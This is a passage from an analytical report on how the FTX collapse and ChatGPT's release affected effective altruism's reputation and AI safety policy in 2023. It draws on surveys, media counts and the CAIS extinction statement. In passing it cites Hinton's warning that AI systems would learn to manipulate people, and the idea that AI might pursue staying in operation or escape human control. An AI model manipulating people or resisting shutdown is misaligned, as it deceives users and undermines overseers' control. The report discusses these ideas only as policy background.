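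The same reader's more serious objection was that a student who had heard of EA in 2021 and thought less of it after the bankruptcy could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. Asking whether students had concerns about EA, and what they were, would have been more useful. The reader also expected opinion to fall once the trial brought more publicity. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect from it, although one thought this could change in the autumn.

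Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults after Bankman-Fried's trial, between July and September 2024, in the first wave of a regular poll called Pulse. About 12 per cent said they had heard of EA, but only an estimated 1 to 2 per cent really had, so the trial had not made EA widely known either. About one in five said they knew of Bankman-Fried. Evidently, most people who knew about the fraud did not know about EA, which largely explains why the public never held the fraud against the movement.

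Nine people in that survey alluded to FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine viewed EA negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. The way the researchers sorted the answers exaggerates the effect somewhat, because anyone who mentioned the scandal passed the strict test of awareness, whereas someone with a vague but favorable idea of EA might not.

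In the second wave, from February to April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults and found awareness of EA unchanged. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the people who knew of EA liked it, and 20 to 28 per cent did not. Under the strict test of awareness, people who knew of both EA and FTX still rated EA lower on average (4.4) than those who knew of EA but not FTX (5.6). But the share who had heard of FTX had fallen by three points to 16 per cent, and awareness of Bankman-Fried seemed to be falling too. The researchers also read a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. These people were slightly less warm than in 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX can hardly explain that drop, since these people had not heard of EA before the survey.

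### The damage inside the movement

EA's own members reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members who responded in December 2022. Thirty-one per cent had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves publicly with EA. Because of the crisis, 58 per cent had concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55 per cent about its community and norms, and only 25 per cent about its principles. This suggests that members mostly blamed the people and institutions around them rather than EA's philosophy.

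Average satisfaction with the community fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale, which West and colleagues described as significant but small. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people who answer such surveys nearly always give scores between 7 and 9.5, so half a point is a large part of the range they use. Of the 951 people who gave scores for both before and after the collapse, 43 per cent had become less satisfied, 53 per cent had not changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied. However, the "before" scores came from memory, and someone who is angry in December may remember being more satisfied in October than they were.

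It is also unclear how typical these members were. Of the 3,567 people who completed the annual EA survey, only 1,012 agreed to answer the extra questions about FTX, and another 300 answered them through a separate link. Rethink Priorities noted that upset members might have been more willing to respond, or might have left before the survey.

Rethink found that EA members who ranked longtermist causes, which include AI risk, more highly had fewer concerns, trusted Open Philanthropy more, and were less inclined to distance themselves from EA. Members who cared most about global poverty and mental health were the most troubled. So even within EA, the scandal seems to have done less damage among the members most likely to prioritize AI risk.

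West and colleagues concluded in June 2023 that the collapse had not affected feelings about EA very much overall. Within a few months, data on what people were doing suggested a worse effect. New pledges to Giving What We Can were running about 70 per cent below 2022. The EA newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, and then lost 153 a month. EA Funds, through which people donate to charities and projects, had its first year-on-year fall in monthly donors in December 2022, and by September 2023 the number of donors was down by about 20 per cent. The introductory page on the movement's main website had its fewest visitors since records began in 2017.

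80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and treats AI risk as a high priority, saw a dip in the first half of 2023 but not a collapse. One of its staff argued that many of the other figures had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022, after a period of exceptional growth.

The surveys and the activity figures can both be right, because they describe different people. Those who take a giving pledge or read an EA newsletter are a small group who already know the movement and are deciding how involved to become. National polls include very few of them. If 2 per cent of adults know of EA and 1 per cent of those mention FTX, a poll of 5,000 people will include about 100 who know of EA and one who mentions FTX. Half of the country's likely pledgers could change their minds without changing any figure in such a poll. People can also tell an interviewer that EA is a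 good idea without giving anything, whereas a pledge commits them to donating a tenth of their income.

It is less certain how much of the decline came from lost reputation. MacAskill published a widely publicised book, *What We Owe the Future*, in the summer of 2022, which makes that year an unusually high baseline. FTX money had paid for outreach that brought in subscribers, so part of the decline may have come from lost funding. The movement also had scandals unrelated to FTX in early 2023. On the other hand, interest in AI rose sharply that year, which should have drawn new people to a movement that had long worried about AI. If it did, the newsletter's losses understate the reputational damage, for the same reason that 70 meetings looked like a success in the invented example.

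According to people who raised money for organisations close to CEA, a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding EA's own growth, a few gave more to make up for the loss of FTX money, and most had not changed. West and colleagues' best guess was that, apart from the loss of FTX itself, fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for the EA community had suffered mildly to moderately. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if the harm had fallen mainly on the EA movement rather than on its causes. The rest of the activity data also fits that explanation, since a fall in giving pledges is serious for EA but is poor evidence of whether policymakers were still willing to talk to AI safety advocates.

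### Nobody surveyed the officials

None of these surveys can show what officials thought. A random poll of 5,000 Americans has roughly a one in 50,000 chance of reaching any particular adult, and only a small group of people wrote AI policy in 2023. The surveys of students and EA members did not target officials.

Officials also resemble the few respondents who knew of both EA and FTX, whose attitudes were much less favourable, more than the 99 per cent who made no connection. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of EA rises with education and income and is higher among people who attended certain elite universities, where governments recruit many of their advisers. Anyone who worked in Congress in 2022 very probably knew who Bankman-Fried was, because he had funded so many campaigns. The reassuring national average may therefore be close to useless as a guide to attitudes in Washington.

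West and colleagues had heard claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, and they found this plausible. But West suspected that EA members in policy jobs overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. No data supported either the claim or West's doubt. When a reader asked, West knew of no plans to study groups that would know of EA without belonging to it, such as machine-learning researchers or the San Francisco technology scene.

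Even if West was right, the link to FTX could have had a political cost. If AI safety advocates in Washington believed the link was very damaging, they might not have asked for meetings, or might have left well-qualified colleagues with EA ties off lists of suggested witnesses. The field would then have lost access even if officials had barely noticed the link and refused nobody.

The movement's leaders also estimated the damage themselves. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy set up a working group, which included MacAskill and staff from CEA and 80,000 Hours, to discuss whether to promote EA less and its separate causes more. The group met twice and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's image among the audiences it most wanted to reach. Its members then rated the damage that the collapse and related events had done to the EA name on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic),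 with 5 as moderate. Their ratings ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5. Nearly all wanted a larger share of outreach to focus on particular causes, and nearly all wanted Open Philanthropy to fund promising projects that would bring people into AI safety generously.

In August, 41 of the 45 people invited to the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run EA organisations, filled in a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much FTX had changed what they did at work at 4.2 on average. They tended to agree that most outreach on AI safety should not present or assume EA ideas (5.4 out of 7), and that the field should include many more people from outside EA (5.7). The organisers also wrote to 54 AI safety experts, and a majority of the 19 who replied thought that most EA-branded organisations that wanted to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand. Thirteen experts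 answered a question about how outsiders who did important AI safety work saw EA, and they split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, with several in the middle.

The respondents were small groups of insiders, chosen partly because the organisers knew them, and they were guessing what other people thought. But they ran much of the movement, and they expected AI safety to do better under its own name. FTX was only one reason to separate AI safety from EA. The working group was also responding to rapid progress in AI and to the growing acceptance of AI risk outside EA, and at least one EA member had argued before the collapse that AI safety needed its own institutions. A field that suddenly becomes popular has good reasons to separate anyway, so it is difficult to say how much of the separation was due to the scandal.

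### Dropping the name

In a follow-up survey of 398 EA community members in December 2023 and early January 2024, 31 per cent said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15 per cent said they had stopped promoting EA for a time. Only about 4 per cent had stopped working on EA projects, and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating. Members who had left altogether were unlikely to fill in the survey, so the real losses were probably larger.

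FTX was one of several causes here too. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction with the community, 13 per cent gave FTX as a very important reason, while 22 per cent complained about how the movement chose its causes. Some members had never liked the label, because they thought of EA as a question to ask rather than an identity. Others disagreed with what prominent EA members were saying about AI.

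These motives are hard to separate even in a single case. In 2025 a journalist asked Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, about effective altruism. She answered that she was no expert on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and had joined Anthropic that January. Some effective altruists found her answer evasive and thought it would do more harm than a plain admission. Others thought she had simply declined to discuss the subject, or that the journalist might have quoted her selectively.

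Concealment can itself carry a political cost. An official who learns from a reporter that a trusted adviser belongs to a movement has reason to be suspicious of both the membership and the adviser's failure to mention it. Such ties are easy to discover, since EA members have left years of forum posts, public pledges and grant announcements. An adviser who keeps quiet may therefore avoid a small political cost now but risk a larger one later. Concealment also makes the evidence unreliable, because officials cannot hold a tie against someone if they do not know about it. If advisers hid their ties successfully for a year, the ties would appear to have had no political cost until somebody published them.

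Caution may also weaken what advocates say about AI itself. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* says that advocates usually tell officials that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should weigh innovation against safety. Officials who hear this would not guess that the speaker thinks everyone might die. They may then mention catastrophe in a press release without taking the danger seriously enough to consider drastic measures.

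That complaint is about softened warnings, not hidden ties to EA, and advocates already had reasons to soften them before FTX collapsed, such as the fear of sounding mad. But if the scandal made them more anxious to seem respectable, part of its political cost would be the policies they never dared to ask for. Most of the 2023 measures were weak, which is consistent with this. But weak measures are also what we would expect from governments reluctant to restrain a profitable new industry, whatever anyone had asked for.

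## ChatGPT and public attention to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so soon after FTX's bankruptcy that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The obvious explanation for the policy gains of 2023 is that ChatGPT drew much more attention to AI from the public, the press and politicians. On this view, governments would have acted even if FTX had not failed.

### How a policy window opens

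The political scientist John Kingdon studied American policymaking in detail to learn why governments take up some subjects and ignore others that matter just as much. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials become concerned about a problem, often because of a crisis. Specialists work on proposals for years, sometimes before anyone in power wants them. Elections, new appointments and changes in the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A policy window is a short period when a government can act because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

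*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells the example that opens Kingdon's book, the creation of health maintenance organizations in the United States in the early 1970s. The cost of public health insurance was a perennial political problem. The head of a policy group had already come across a possible solution, competing private insurers, and could offer it when the government wanted an answer.

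If Kingdon is right, a rise in attention helps people who already have a policy to propose, but does not produce one by itself. Those people have to act quickly, because officials may soon decide that they have dealt with the problem or start worrying about another one.

### How much attention rose

ChatGPT was free, and anyone could use it by typing into a web page. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, which made it the fastest-growing app in history, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

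Press coverage of AI also grew after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 distinct articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many, although the abstract reports a tenfold rise. The later articles gave more space to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. The study found articles through Google searches and left out sites that require a subscription, such as The New York Times and The Washington Post, so it measured what the general public could read, not necessarily what officials read.

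*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine that February. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, a week later.

ChatGPT had introduced people to what AI could do, and GPT-4 probably mattered to politics because it gave them an idea of how fast AI was improving. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in about the bottom 10 per cent. Anyone who had followed both releases, less than four months apart, had reason to wonder about the next model. The March open letter asked for a pause on models that did not exist yet, those more powerful than GPT-4.

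The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI also rose, from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. In August, Pew surveyed 11,201 adults from an online panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift". The rise may understate the effect of ChatGPT, which was released before the December survey.

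Greater awareness of AI does not fully explain the rise in concern. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by only 7 points, to 33 per cent, while concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about extinction. In the same survey, 53 per cent thought AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private. People can also be concerned about AI and still care more about prices or crime, so these figures measure worry better than salience.

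The most widely used measure of politicians' attention to AI comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries. Mentions rose 74 per cent, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Britain had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240.

These totals depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted repeated mentions in one session only once and covered slightly fewer countries, and the total for 2023 fell to 1,557. Britain's total since 2016 fell from 1,490 to 710, even though the new count included an extra year, and Spain took first place with 1,200. It is fairly safe to say that legislators talked more about AI in 2023, but not that British legislators talked about it most.

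AI was still a minor subject in parliaments in 2023. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, classifies only 1.06 per cent of that year's substantive speech as being about AI.

The evidence on hearings in the United States Congress is less clear. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers testimony from 28 AI hearings that year, but the group, which technology companies fund, gave no figure for 2022. Other accounts give a sense of the mood. The Center for AI and Digital Policy recorded that Representative Nancy Mace read out a statement written by ChatGPT. In one week of May, congressional committees scheduled three AI hearings, including one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. American Action Forum's *AI Trending in Congress* remarked that Congress was "as prone to fads as the rest of humanity". Committee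 reports allow a better comparison over time. Stanford HAI found 136 mentions of AI in reports from the 2023–24 Congress, 83.8 per cent more than in those from the previous one.

### From attention to policy

With Kingdon's theory and these figures, the case for attention as the cause of the 2023 gains goes as follows:

1. Attention to AI rose sharply after November 2022.
2. Governments under sudden pressure to respond look for proposals that already exist.
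3. AI safety advocates had some.
4. The FTX scandal removed neither the attention nor the proposals.

If all this is true, AI safety could make policy gains in 2023 despite the FTX scandal. Public attention to AI clearly rose, whatever the exact numbers. The other premises need closer examination.

There is good evidence that politicians were looking for ideas. In August 2023, Senator Todd Young, a Republican in a new bipartisan group on AI, told Bloomberg Law, "We're visiting hundreds of people" (*AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*). In Britain, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, ministers put growth ahead of emerging risks in their March white paper but acknowledged that developments such as ChatGPT could shift the balance. They announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute the following month, and a government moving that quickly has little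 time to develop its own programme.

However, attention often produced talk rather than policy. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 report, members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before. Yet countries around the world passed only 28 AI-related laws, down from 39. Laws take time to pass, so some that ChatGPT prompted would have come later. But the drop fits the pattern of 2023, when the American and British governments mostly chose measures that needed no new law. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI, Power and the Public Interest* that voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes fell far short of the historic danger that governments claimed to be addressing. In Kingdon's terms, there was plenty of attention and many proposals, but political will only for easy measures.

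Some of AI safety's policy ideas predated ChatGPT. A few people in the field had argued for controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020, and AI safety writing had reached the British government by 2021. Much of the detail came later. *On the UK Summit*, a blog post from November 2023, lists suggestions for the British taskforce that several people published that July, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Lennart Heim of GovAI, a research group on AI policy. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published a briefing paper for the British government, warning that the country was "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI and should act at once. These later proposals were written in response to a new opportunity. In November 2022, AI safety mainly had people who could write policies quickly, rather than finished policies.

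The scandal did not stop those people. Open Philanthropy still had its money, and Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared there in recent months, most of them linked to EA. One of these groups, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had launched in August and had already met two dozen lawmakers. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had once been active in EA but had recently tried to distance himself from it. The scandal may have changed how some advocates presented themselves without ending their access to lawmakers.

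But the argument requires only that enough attention and proposals remained after the scandal for governments to act. The scandal could still have done hidden harm, such as the missing meetings in the invented example.

### Why not in 2020, and why not for longer

OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. It could write passable essays, and AI safety advocates were already warning about what such systems might lead to, but no government responded with measures comparable to those of 2023.

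One reason is that few people used it or saw it at work. OpenAI gave access to developers who applied. Clingendael's *Decoding ChatGPT's Success* (2024) notes that until ChatGPT, people were most familiar with narrow AI, which does one defined task, such as identifying objects in a picture. A politician who heard about a general-purpose system in 2020 had nothing to compare it with. The COVID-19 pandemic also left governments little time for other dangers.

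The GPT-3 case therefore supports the view that proposals achieve little without attention. It also shows that AI safety could fail to make policy gains even when no scandal was holding it back, since FTX was then a year old and still solvent. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 was also a weaker system, so officials who tried it might reasonably have felt less alarmed.

The years after 2023 pose a different problem for the attention argument. In December 2024, Leicht wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". California's governor had vetoed a bill to require safety testing of frontier models. Leicht also thought Biden's executive order was in danger, and President Trump revoked it seven weeks later.

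Leicht, a policy researcher, blamed much of the trouble on timing. Advocates wanted rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, so companies would feel the costs at once while nobody's life got noticeably better. The fight over these rules also gave opponents time to organise. He thought advocates should have concentrated on institutions such as the safety institutes, which made fewer enemies and could advise governments at the next opportunity to pass rules. He conceded that this advice is weaker if the danger might arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning, because advocates could then wait too long for a better moment.

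Others had also expected interest to fade. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in some sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, players took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but this one illustrates how acting on a problem can make people feel they have dealt with it.

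Yet attention to AI in general kept growing. Mentions in legislatures rose another 21.3 per cent in 2024, to 1,889, on Stanford HAI's revised count. *Meeting the Coming Wave* reports that AI's share of parliamentary speech reached 1.70 per cent in 2026. Part of what changed was the subject, as the share of AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in 2026. The window for AI safety narrowed while politicians were talking about AI more than ever, so the amount of attention cannot be the whole explanation.

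### The same attention, other policies

The main objection is that public attention explains why governments acted on AI in 2023, but not why some of them acted on frontier risk. After ChatGPT's release, an official could have worried about jobs, privacy, cheating in schools, disinformation or copyright without taking any interest in whether AI might escape human control.

Research on how the news media set political agendas has long drawn a similar distinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who found that the news media influence which issues people think about much more than their opinions on those issues. The paper applies this theory of agenda-setting to the Swedish debate on AI. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October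 2023, found 318, and kept the 74 that were actually about AI. Three academics classified each piece by whether its main argument concerned a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

The number of pieces rose markedly after ChatGPT's release, but most of the increase in warnings concerned present risks. Over the whole period, 31 pieces discussed present risks, 11 discussed long-term risk and 32 discussed no risk. None of the 14 pieces by politicians raised long-term risk. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four. The study covers only 74 articles from one country, so it is limited evidence about London or Washington, but it suggests that ChatGPT did not automatically make people talk about extinction.

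Italy was the first of the other governments to act. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes to meet these concerns. The order was a tougher response to a chatbot than anything the British or American government tried that year, but it had nothing to do with AI safety.

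China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 report, they applied to services with implications for the public, and officials had softened the wording beforehand. An earlier version told companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the later one told them to take effective measures to improve it. In October, Chinese authorities published a detailed draft defining safety risks. As Matsakis describes it, a company would sample 4,000 pieces of content from each training database and blacklist the database if more than 5 per cent of them contained "illegal and negative information". "Safety" here largely meant control over what a chatbot might tell people. A few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described the dangers of AI quite differently.

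The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. ChatGPT has many uses, so it did not fit the draft law well. According to a law-journal article by Yoo, some EU regulators wanted to class such systems as "high-risk", while others replied that software that merely generates text was "not risky at all". The member states' governments had agreed in late 2022 that some duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places this agreement just after the launch of ChatGPT, probably too soon for the launch to have caused it. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and proposed separate rules for foundation models, a change that Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* attributes to the urgency ChatGPT created. In December, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose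 models and stricter ones for models that posed "systemic risk".

The European result only partly supports the objection. The Act was mainly about uses of AI, but it ended up with binding rules for the most capable models, which, according to Leicht, AI safety advocates had pushed for. The advocates got these rules added to a law that others had started for other reasons.

AI policy in the Gulf had more to do with economic growth than with the dangers of AI. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which applies Kingdon's theory to the region, identifies Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, as the main driver of the country's AI policy.

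These cases fit Kingdon's theory fairly well, because each government responded to AI with what it already had. Italy had a privacy law, China had a system of censorship, and the EU had a bill in progress. Britain and the United States are harder to explain with this theory, because neither government had a plan for frontier risk ready. Britain had a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, and the United States had the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

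People in these countries also differed in how they saw the problem. According to Chamber of Progress, by the end of 2023 Congress had moved from discussing a new federal agency to discussing specific harms and remedies. Republicans tended to raise competition with China, while Democrats tended to raise discrimination, misinformation and jobs. Chamber of Progress has an interest in light regulation, but the range of concerns it describes is believable.

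Delegates at Bletchley discussed more than frontier risk. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. But AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* criticised the organisers for choosing hypothetical futures over present harms, such as the low pay of Kenyan workers who labelled toxic material for ChatGPT. Critics like AlgorithmWatch could draw on the same rise in public attention as AI safety advocates, so ministers must have had some further reason to build a summit around the advocates' concerns, such as who was making the case to them and whom they trusted.

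## Scientists and company heads as messengers

A minister who read about ChatGPT in early 2023 and wondered whether AI was dangerous could not check the answer, so it mattered a great deal who gave it. One explanation of that year's policy gains is that the warning about extinction came from famous scientists and the heads of AI companies. If officials listened to them and hardly noticed the effective altruism movement behind some of them, the FTX scandal, which mainly discredited that movement, would have done little harm to the case for AI safety.

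A credentialed messenger is a speaker whom officials trust for scientific or professional standing rather than membership of a movement. This trust depends on having expertise and on seeming to have nothing to gain if the listener agrees. Few people had both in 2023. The head of an AI company knew what its engineers were building but had to sell it. Officials might suspect that an AI safety campaigner, who had no product to sell, had settled on the conclusion years earlier.

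### What the public and experts thought of the warning

The cleanest test of whether the messenger matters would be to show everyone the same warning, attributed to a prize-winning scientist for some readers and to an EA charity for others. Surveys on extinction risk test this less directly, by asking people whether they agree with the warning or feel moved by it.

The warning most of them use is the extinction-risk statement of 30 May 2023, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised. Rethink Priorities polled American adults on it on 2 and 3 June, and 59 per cent agreed while 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection was that other problems deserved priority. Of the objectors, 23.4 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent expected people to keep it under control.

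People could agree with the extinction warnings without caring very much about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports testing different messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. So if the extinction warnings changed policy, they probably did so by persuading officials directly, since few voters were likely to press their representatives about extinction.

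Experts also agreed more on the need for concern than on the reasons for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The sample is small, and agreeing that researchers should be concerned does not mean expecting extinction. But the survey suggests that a short, general warning could attract many more signatures than a detailed account of the danger.

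### From the pause letter to a single sentence

More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. They described "an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few of the signatories worked at the leading laboratories, which is unsurprising because the letter asked those laboratories to stop work.

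The White House did not seem alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer, had published an article arguing that six months was far too little and that the moratorium should be worldwide and indefinite. Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about this at a briefing on 30 March (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). She laughed when he asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). The following Tuesday, a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he replied. "Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*).

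At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems would learn to manipulate people from everything people had written. They might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, he said, "but after that, maybe not". He was not sure the problem had a solution.

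Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, and he asked the government to regulate AI. He also supported requiring developers of the largest models to register for a government licence. The following week he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI safety, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

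On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a signed 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He said a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. He first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

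More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Signatures from people like Kane made the comparison with nuclear war harder to dismiss as a computer scientist's exaggeration.

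The organisers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. For a belief to be common knowledge, people must share it and also know that the others share it. Hendrycks said that even people in AI thought there were only "a handful of doomers", while many researchers admitted their concern in private. Once the list was public, researchers who agreed with it risked less by saying so, and politicians could point to the names when they raised the subject. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the aim as bringing extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without looking extreme.

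### How Sunak and the White House responded

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter the day it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war would concern people, and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also thought Britain could lead on regulation by working with companies and other countries.

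Sunak's tone began to change before the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) reported that he called for "guardrails" on 18 May, and he met three AI company heads six days later. His government had announced its AI taskforce in April, before Hinton left Google. The statement also did not change British policy immediately. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

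A week later, though, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that the claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The clearest trace of the statement is in a speech Sunak gave on 26 October, days before the Bletchley summit. Chan (2023) reported that he called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority and likened it to pandemics and nuclear war. This repeated the Center's sentence almost word for word. In the same speech he warned against regulating AI too quickly, so he had accepted the Center's description of the danger without concluding that strict rules were urgent.

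The American response was vaguer. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that on 30 May a reporter asked whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. Without saying yes or no, Jean-Pierre replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, that the country had to reduce its risks to benefit from it, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

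Jean-Pierre also called the statement a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". She had probably confused it with the March letter, which Musk had signed, since he is not among the prominent names on this one. Her answer is some evidence against the view that scientific standing persuaded the White House, because she mentioned none of the scientists and treated the news as a business story. But she had only a few seconds to respond, so her answer is a poor guide to what the officials who later drafted Biden's order had read.

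### Were the speakers outside effective altruism?

Hinton and Bengio best fit the definition of a credentialed messenger. They owed their standing to decades of research on neural networks rather than to any movement. Bengio's main worries in May 2023 were also fairly ordinary ones for a security official, and sharing them did not require caring about trillions of future people. He told the Associated Press that he feared people would use AI to destabilise democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

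Altman is harder to classify because he had been talking about the end of the world long before ChatGPT. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reports that he told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to it, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Senators in May 2023 nevertheless saw him as the head of the company that had made ChatGPT, regardless of what the effective altruists on his staff believed.

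Dario Amodei had by far the closest ties of the three company heads. His company had received most of the money that FTX spent on AI, and his sister Daniela, who also signed the statement, is married to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. He still met Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and Sunak within about six months of the bankruptcy, although any officials avoiding people with links to FTX would have had an obvious reason to avoid him.

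This is fairly good evidence that a link to FTX did not stop governments from working with someone they needed. It is weaker evidence about everyone else. Anthropic was one of very few companies that could build a frontier model, so officials who wanted to regulate such models could hardly leave it out. They could more easily have left out the director of a small research charity with the same link.

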